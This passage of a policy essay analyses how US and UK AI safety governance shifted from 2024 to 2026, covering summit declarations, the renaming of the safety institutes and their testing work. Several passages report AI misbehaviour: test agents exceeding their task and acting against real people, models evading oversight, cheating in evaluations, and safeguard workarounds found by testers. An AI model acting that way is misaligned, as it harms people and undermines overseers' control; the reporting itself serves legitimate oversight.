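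An agency rule is harder to repeal than an executive order. An agency normally makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final version, and it normally has to follow the same steps to repeal the rule, with reasons that will stand up in court. The order's reporting duty was on its way to becoming such a rule. Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 and took comments until 11 October, but Baker McKenzie's *United States* notes that the department had not issued a final rule when Trump repealed the order.

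Congress might have struck down the rule even if Commerce had finished it that winter. The Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress overturn rules from the last months of the previous administration by simple majorities, if the president agrees. To avoid that risk, Commerce would have had to finish the rule by about the summer of 2024, before it had proposed it.

A rule also needs an administration willing to enforce it. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced AI technology and was due to take effect on 15 May. Before that date, Trump's Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind it formally later (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). On 26 February 2026, the department sent the White House a final rule intended to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it about two weeks later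 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). By then, the Diffusion Rule had gone unenforced for ten months without a formal repeal. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

A statute would have offered the most protection, because a president cannot repeal one alone on the first day in office. Repeal takes both houses of Congress and the president, or enough votes to override a veto. Even a statute can be weakly enforced or underfunded. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but Congress did not pass it.

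Statutes may also explain why the rules on agency use of AI came back. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024), known as M-24-10, was based on two acts of Congress as well as Biden's order. Trump's repeal left those acts in place, so OMB still had a legal reason to keep some policy. Some people's jobs also depended on the policy. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, and the new memo kept the role. This fits Patashnik's view that reforms last when they create organisations and routines. The reporting duty, by contrast, had created little beyond a survey, and the companies that filled it in had no obvious reason to want the duty back.

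### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The plan Trump had requested, *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out on 23 July 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises the plan's focus as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export controls. Yet the plan kept a fair amount of safety work. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists an "AI evaluations ecosystem" among its main initiatives, alongside fewer regulations and support for open models.

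The plan recommended that the renamed US safety institute evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers), control (keeping a model within limits even if it tries to evade them) and resistance to attack. These are central topics in AI safety research.

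On biosecurity, the plan was tougher than Biden's order in one respect. Both called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Biden's order suggested that a supplier's attestation could be enough, but the plan called for enforcement mechanisms instead of voluntary attestation.

The plan did not restore mandatory reporting by developers. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, which would narrow the framework but still leave it covering security risks. The plan consisted only of recommendations, so its safety proposals would have no effect unless agencies acted on them and funded them. The proposed evaluations of frontier models also depended on developers' cooperation.

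### The reporting duty and the five checks

The clearest loss from the repeal is AI developers' reporting duty, whose mandate ended on 20 January 2025. Commerce could still survey industries that matter to defence, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to survey AI developers. Funding and staffing figures are of little use in measuring this loss, because Commerce had planned to collect the reports through an existing survey programme.

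Reporting under the order began only about a year before the repeal. Commerce sent out its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. By October, companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they changed any decision. Commerce thought that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold. The immediate loss was therefore small, but the reporting duty would have covered more models as training runs grew.

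The order's reporting requirement offered the government advance notice and a view of companies' private test results, but not access to the models themselves. Under the proposed rule, a developer would have had to declare any large training run planned for the next six months and then answer the Commerce Department's questions within 30 days. Officials who learn of a dangerous capability this way have time to prepare for it. If they rely on published results, the company decides what they learn and when.

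After the repeal, developers above the threshold in Biden's order were no longer legally required to answer the government. Trump's June 2026 order invited developers to submit models for government review before release but kept participation voluntary, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

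## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on the risks and benefits of AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain led the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Governments ended each summit with a declaration that had no legal force, so they could drop a promise just by leaving it out of the next declaration.

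The table compares the four declarations. For Seoul it uses the ministers' statement, which contained the most specific promises.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight | Threats to information integrity, market concentration, digital divides | None, beyond "potential security aspects" |
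| Main promises | Build a shared scientific view of the risks; write national policies to match | Propose thresholds for severe risk; work on testing guidelines | Study AI's effects on jobs and energy; continue work on transparency | Cooperate on access, skills and adoption |
| Follow-up | Another summit in 2024 | Threshold proposals before Paris | A list of other bodies' meetings | No date or task |
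| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 |
| US, China and Britain | All three | US and Britain | China | All three |

### What governments undertook at Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or developers failed to control them. The governments made only loose promises to study the risks together and to write their own policies, with better safety tests and more openness from developers. Ten of the countries and the EU, but not China, also joined ten technology companies in a separate statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023).

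The same ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to cooperate on safety science, which led to a network of their safety institutes. Ministers from a larger group then described the dangers more specifically in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). They were worried about models that could help terrorists and other non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and about models that might escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2024).

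The ministers' main promise was to identify risk thresholds, the levels at which a frontier model's risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could take a model to those levels. Officials would therefore have judged a model as if it had no safeguards. If governments had agreed that being able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen crossed a threshold, a developer could not have called a model with that ability low-risk just because its filters usually blocked such requests. The remaining question would have been whether the filters were good enough. Without common thresholds, each developer decides which abilities count as dangerous, so two developers can classify the same ability differently.

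Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the countries had committed to developing shared thresholds, but the ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They could have met this aim by circulating a proposal that everyone then rejected. They also didn't specify what would happen to a model that crossed a threshold. Still, the promise had both a subject and a deadline, unlike most of the summit promises.

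### How the Paris text shrank

French officials originally planned a more ambitious closing statement than the one the summit produced. A December 2024 draft proposed an international consensus on AI governance and a new global forum to which the network of safety institutes would contribute, as Hersey (2024) reported in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*. In *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, Hersey (2025) compared an early draft with the final text. The draft promised "clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul, which included developers' promise to publish safety frameworks. In the final text, governments only "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and the network is no longer mentioned.

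The cuts had been made by 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened. Transformer's *Leaked* printed the whole draft as it stood on that date, and it already lacks the monitoring promise, the network and the thresholds. It is almost word for word the declaration that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published afterwards. Neither bargaining in Paris nor the American speech there can therefore explain the cuts. President Trump had taken office ten days before the draft, and the drafters may have been trying to win his signature, but the drafts don't show who asked for which changes.

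The loss of the monitoring promise is less significant than it looks, because the promise never got beyond a draft. In Seoul, too, governments had only chosen to "note" the companies' commitments, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris summit did not change the status of those commitments. An incrementalist would find the lack of progress disappointing but would not consider it a reversal.

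The network was reframed more than it was dropped. Its work continued at the summit in a separate "Trust in AI" track, along with the international scientific report and the companies' commitments, according to the Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The track had a low profile, though. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London security think tank RUSI, describes organisations hastily arranging sessions on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the scientific report was discussed in a back room.

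The thresholds were a real loss. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, set no new deadline for them and did not explain their absence, yet 21 of the 27 countries that had made the promise in Seoul signed it. New Delhi did not revive the idea. No government announced that it had given up on shared thresholds, so this is a clear case of what *Dismantling public policy* calls dismantling by default. The promise was also easy to drop because no official was responsible for delivering the thresholds and no company had built anything around them.

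### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris declaration, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the declaration but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more attention to national security. It denied following Washington and pointed out that it had signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July.

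The complaint had some substance. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of UK AISI, told Transformer that the leaked draft contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was no clearer about global governance and had only a general sentence on security. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits. The official reasons are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though this doesn't prove that Britain was following the United States.

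The US government declined to set out its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. The best guide to its thinking is the speech that Vice President J. D. Vance gave on 11 February. Vance told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and argued roughly as follows:

1. AI could bring enormous benefits in medicine, jobs and national security. Leaders at conferences like this one tend to be too averse to risk, and restricting AI just as it takes off would paralyse it.
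2. Regulation favours companies that are already large. Small firms struggle to pay for compliance with European privacy law, for instance, and some simply block European users. When a big company asks for safety rules, governments should ask who would benefit.
3. The countries that build power stations and chip factories will lead in AI. In the words that The Spectator's *Read* put at the top of its transcript, "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".
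4. Some concerns about safety are legitimate, but governments have limited attention and should spend it on the opportunity.

The full transcript of JD Vance's remarks at the Paris AI Summit is in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), and a version with corrected grammar is in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025).

The argument about large companies is the best of these. A rule that costs every firm the same amount hurts small firms most, and incumbents have often lobbied for rules that their rivals could not afford. But the argument is weak against the Seoul thresholds, because they covered frontier models, which only a few very rich developers could build. Also, not all of the biggest companies had been asking for safety rules. OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047 only months earlier.

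The fourth step depends on a premise that Vance did not defend. Putting opportunity first makes sense if severe harm is unlikely or if governments can repair the damage later, but someone who fears an engineered pandemic believes neither. The dangers Vance discussed were censorship, surveillance and the theft of American technology by authoritarian states. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

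The speech also explains the refusal to sign less well than it seems to. The Paris declaration imposed no safety rules, and its stated priorities included helping innovation to thrive and avoiding market concentration, both of which Vance favoured. A simpler explanation may be the declaration's language about diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, which Transformer had predicted from the leaked draft would put off the new administration.

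### France's case for a broader agenda

France had its own reasons for moving away from catastrophic risk. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction" for which there was no evidence. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* (2025) called for AI that serves everyone, under inclusive governance that preserves national sovereignty. Macron still disagreed with Vance at the summit and defended the need for rules.

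The broader agenda in Paris arguably succeeded in two ways. Twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley, including China, which had stayed out of the Seoul agreement. The summit also took up harms that the earlier ones had treated lightly. Delegates discussed AI's energy use for the first time at a summit and planned a network of observatories to follow AI's effects on work. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the inclusion of information integrity. These issues are probably more pressing for a country with no frontier developer than whether an American model might deceive its makers.

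Critics replied that more countries had signed because the text required less of them. Jessica Galissaire told Euronews (2025) that when so many governments draft together, the smallest common denominator "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes". The comparison with Bletchley is also a little unfair, since only about 100 people attended that summit and countries that were not there could not sign.

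Critics made the more damaging point that Paris did little about the neglected harms either. Reporters Without Borders found no concrete measures on information integrity. Claire Fernandez, who runs the digital rights organisation EDRi, told Hersey that the summit had "completely ignored" AI's harms to people and the environment. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported that even the broader promises shrank during drafting, with cuts to the passages on human rights, job protections and the environment. But Nick Moës of The Future Society, a governance think tank, called the planned energy observatory an important step forward.

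The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because France could have broadened the agenda without abandoning the work on thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had devoted whole sections of their statement to innovation and inclusivity, including small firms, energy use and developing countries, and still promised to work on thresholds.

### New Delhi's voluntary commitments

India promised to bring back some focus on safety. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table". But he also thought that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park", because two years had passed and the worst had not happened. Those two years are weak evidence about the safety of models that had not yet been built. The week before the article appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned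 that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

At the New Delhi summit, safety became one of seven themes. A working group led by Brazil and Japan planned a shared collection of testing tools and a global governance framework, but the declaration included only the tools. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

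This helps to explain why the United States could endorse the declaration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reported. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba also endorsed it, but agreement among these governments is less remarkable because the text did not require any of them to do anything.

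Companies made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers took part, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They promised to produce anonymised statistics on how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and to strengthen evaluations of models in different languages and cultural settings. The second promise could improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developer tested less. But neither promise commits a company to look for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model that has them.

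*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives attendance as 600,000 for New Delhi and just over 1,000 for Paris, while the other Brookings article gives 300,000 for New Delhi. India had opened the event to the public, so either figure mostly counts visitors to something like a trade fair. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). At least 20 heads of state and government came, but attendees told NBC News that they saw fewer senior policymakers than at earlier summits (*India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026). Alanoca and Okolo also write that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions.

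### Lost undertakings and the Geneva summit

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the summit declarations changed mostly in emphasis, from catastrophe to growth. Omitting the word "safety" from a declaration does not close a testing body or release a company from a duty. But governments did drop two undertakings, the thresholds and Bletchley's promise to "intensify and sustain" cooperation on frontier risks, partly through further AI safety summits. They kept meeting, but after Seoul they no longer used the leaders' declarations to set themselves work on those risks.

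Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Some European officials had wanted to end the series after Paris because it produced so little, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. One governance expert told Transformer that continuing the series mattered more than any single declaration, since governments would want a forum already in place if something went badly wrong. Lucia Velasco, a researcher at Oxford, has proposed splitting the work in two. A small group of leading AI countries and companies would deal with the safety of advanced models, and a larger group would consider how AI can serve the public. This might make concrete promises possible again, since the United States and China have little reason to discuss their most sensitive models with a hundred other governments. But it would also leave most countries out of decisions about risks they share. Rachel Adams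 of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa says mainstream discussions of AI safety already pay too little attention to developing countries.

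## The renaming of the British and American safety institutes, 2025

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. Both bodies test advanced models and study their risks.

### Britain's three documents

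Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference. His department explained it in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, Kyle made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), and wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee.

The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It also gained a wider choice of models to test. Kyle (2025) wrote in the letter that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute needs a developer's cooperation to see a closed model before release, but it can download an open one, including a Chinese one, without permission.

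The institute's mandate shrank, at least on paper, when it dropped bias and freedom of speech. The press release ruled out a focus on either, yet it also quoted Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true only if the institute had never been concerned with bias. Kyle told Parliament roughly that, saying security risks were the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed. But according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, when Rishi Sunak set up the institute as prime minister in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

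Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, complained that it was unclear whether anyone would now deal with these harms. Kyle answered that his department handled them elsewhere, mainly through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports people who develop remedies for discrimination. The scheme is useful, but it does not replace a state laboratory that could check frontier models for bias, so Kyle's answer does not seem to resolve Birtwistle's complaint.

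The press release also did not mention that people might lose control of an AI system. Its examples were weapons, cyberattacks and crime, so a reader could easily have concluded that the institute would now study only deliberate misuse of AI. Kyle corrected this in the statement and the letter. He cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that Britain must not ignore them.

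### The American statement

The Trump administration nearly kept the word "safety" in the American institute's name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that renamed the institute but largely kept its responsibilities. Two days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said at an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?", and promised that the government would not regulate the answer, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

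The final announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), had a harsher tone. Lutnick complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description because the old institute worked through voluntary agreements and guidance and could not limit anyone.

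The list of tasks below the quotation is much less dramatic. CAISI would write guidelines and help industry to develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for national security risks and coordinate with other agencies. It would also do several things that suited the new administration's priorities:

- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign AI;
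- look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as more attention to what commercial AI could do and continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

The department narrowed CAISI's mandate by telling it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. A sceptical official could use that phrase to exclude loss of control, which nobody can demonstrate in full until it happens. The statement also mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, although an American model could deceive its own developer. However, the list of examples is not exhaustive, and CAISI has since published a research post on cheating in evaluations of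 AI agents.

### The five checks applied

The table compares each institute before its renaming with its position by December 2026.

| Check | UK AISI, before | UK AISI, by December 2026 | CAISI, before | CAISI, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | All risks, from bias to catastrophe | Serious security risks, including loss of control; no focus on bias | Defining AI risks and advising on how to reduce them | "Demonstrable" security risks, foreign models, opposition to foreign regulation |
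| Money and staff | Part of the science department | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff, a further £120 million promised | Part of the standards agency, NIST | $10 million a year, no permanent director |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| Legal force | None | None | None | None |
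| Work done | Research on misuse, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society | The same areas, plus harder cyber tests, open models and oversight of AI agents | Evaluations and guidance | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026, but no new public reports since the summer |

Neither institute had legal powers that the renamings could weaken. The budget figures all date from after the renamings, so they are more useful for comparing the two institutes than for measuring how each has changed.

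### UK AISI since the renaming

UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It employs more than 100 technical staff and is awarding over £15 million in outside research grants. In October 2026, the government announced a package of AI measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the package included an additional £120 million for the institute. That is nearly two years' funding at the existing rate.

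The institute also has good access to models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A peer replied that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted Parliament to let the institute delay or prevent a launch. The minister did not dispute this account, but did not offer that power and said that each sector's regulators were best placed to deal with the risks.

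A month earlier the MP Anneliese Dodds had made a similar point in the Commons. According to Hansard, she said the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Dodds was right that a tester with no power over releases can't prevent much, but the institute had no such power before it was renamed either.

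UK AISI's published tests have become harder. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It also warned that its simulations were easier than real targets because they lacked some of the usual security features. It then built harder networks in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre.

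OpenAI's two newest models have beaten the hardest of these, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than the earlier network and no way in planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. They also ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them.

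The result is still impressive as evidence of what the institute can do. UK AISI could obtain leading models without their safeguards, build a test that distinguished them from an only slightly older model, and publish a finding that both the developer's competitors and its critics would welcome. It will soon need a harder test, because this one can't measure further improvement once a model succeeds every time.

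Cyberattacks are an obvious subject for a "security" institute, so its research on loss of control is a better test of whether the new name narrowed the work. UK AISI lists alignment (whether models behave as intended) and control (how to oversee them if they don't) among its research areas. It also studies whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on the institute's pre-release model tests to examine whether a monitor could still catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They wrote that "alignment is not solved" and found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

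Some research on AI's effects on society also continued. UK AISI ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in the journal *Science*. On its home page, the institute still gives its aim as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

The institute has also acted on Kyle's instruction to test models of any origin. In 2026 it measured how far the best open models lagged behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, and found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, UK AISI had put the gap at six to ten months. The gap matters for policy because a government that persuades a developer to restrict a closed model may have only a few months before an open model can do the same things.

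In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. This was the most serious interruption to its work, and it was unrelated to the renaming. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October the institute had tightened the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them, and it was ready to resume most of the work. It did less testing for several weeks, so on a strict reading the check on work shows a temporary fall. But the institute was correcting its own mistake, which is closer to Lindblom's idea of muddling through than to dismantling.

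### CAISI's agreements and its troubles

CAISI kept testing after it was renamed. It kept the agreements the institute had announced with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 but renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. A Commerce spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In its first year, CAISI also published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

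On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models under these agreements before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Officials from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The 2025 statement referred only to unclassified evaluations, so the US government's access has grown.

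NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. This is the best evidence that American testing continued after the renaming, but it is weaker than it looks. The total seems to combine tests done before and after the models' release, and NIST did not say how many took place before June 2025. The total also does not show how thorough the tests were or what developers changed because of them.

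The agreements are also voluntary. When the US government cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls rather than any power held by CAISI.

CAISI fares poorly on money and staff. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That budget has to cover tests of models from five of the world's most ambitious AI developers. The centre went through significant changes at the start of Trump's second term and has lost staff, though neither Axios nor the Associated Press says how many.

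CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department then picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. Axios reported that Burns was in the job for four days. Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, was in charge when CAISI signed the May agreements but resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting director. By November CAISI still had no permanent head.

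The White House has taken a larger part in running the centre. In the spring of 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings that the industry disliked, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could easily happen, since an influential patron may help a testing body get access to models but also make it harder for the body to publish bad news about them.

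CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The newest assessment on its website covers GLM-5.2, which came out in June. CAISI has more access to models than ever, but other researchers can't judge the quality of its unpublished tests or learn from them. This is nearly the reverse of the hypothetical Office for AI Innovation, which kept publishing after it lost early access to models.

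The centre does have some supporters. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support, and is the sort of constituency a reform needs, according to Patashnik's theory. In June a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funds for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) explained. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the list of June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI".

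### Whether the names mattered

Soon after the first American renaming, Paulo Carvao (2025) argued that the new name reflected a move from reducing long-term risk to putting innovation and speed first. He wrote that "language is never neutral", because the way people describe an institution reflects how they understand its purpose.

The new names could affect the institutes' work. Researchers who worry about loss of control may not apply to a centre for innovation. Officials looking for savings may first cut projects that no longer seem to fit the name. Foreign institutes may wonder whether they still have a partner, although the international network of institutes later changed its name too.

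Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that in Britain, superficial checks done in the name of "security" might clear systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. She had some grounds for concern, because the press release announcing the British institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services. The institute's later work does not look superficial, but the institute still depends on developers' goodwill for early access to their models.

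The opposite view is that the new names protected the work. A government that dislikes the word "safety" may be willing to fund "security" or "standards", even if the staff do the same work. MacKenzie took a similar view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties.

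Research on alignment and loss of control, the work that "safety" described best, is still among the British institute's main subjects nearly two years after the renaming, and funding is rising. This is the most useful evidence on whether names steer institutions, because if they did, that research should have shrunk first. Work on bias did lose its place, but Kyle explicitly ordered its removal, and an AI Safety Institute would presumably have dropped it too under the same instruction.

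The American record also suggests that the name itself had little effect. CAISI's access grew in May 2026 under the name that Carvao had criticised, as officials worried about the hacking abilities of new models. Its directors left and its reports stopped before the second renaming, so the change to "Super Intelligence" cannot have caused either. A lack of enthusiasm for AI safety may partly explain the small budget, but it would also explain the choice of name, and it would remain if the name were changed back.

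A defender of Carvao could reply that the replacement words differed, since "security" gave the British institute a purpose that finance ministers respect, while "standards and innovation" made the American one sound like a service for companies. Two institutes under very different governments are too few to test that explanation. The theory that renaming protected the American institute is even harder to test, because nobody knows what Trump would have done to a body that kept its old name. The draft title "Center for AI Safety and Leadership" suggests that at least some officials thought the institute could survive with "safety" in its name.

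Better evidence would include records of why ministers chose the names and budgets, the reasons staff gave for leaving, and the number and background of applicants before and after the renaming. Burns's brief appointment is a small piece of evidence about hiring. He had worked at two frontier developers and was willing to lead a centre with "innovation" in its name, and the Commerce Department, not Burns, reversed the appointment.

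## How developers rewrote their safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

Neither the British nor the American institute can stop a release, so when a test finds something dangerous, the developer's own safety framework mostly determines what happens next. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and others joined later, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks and have since rewritten them, some more than once. The newer versions mostly require more reporting and outside review than the old ones, but contain weaker commitments about stopping.

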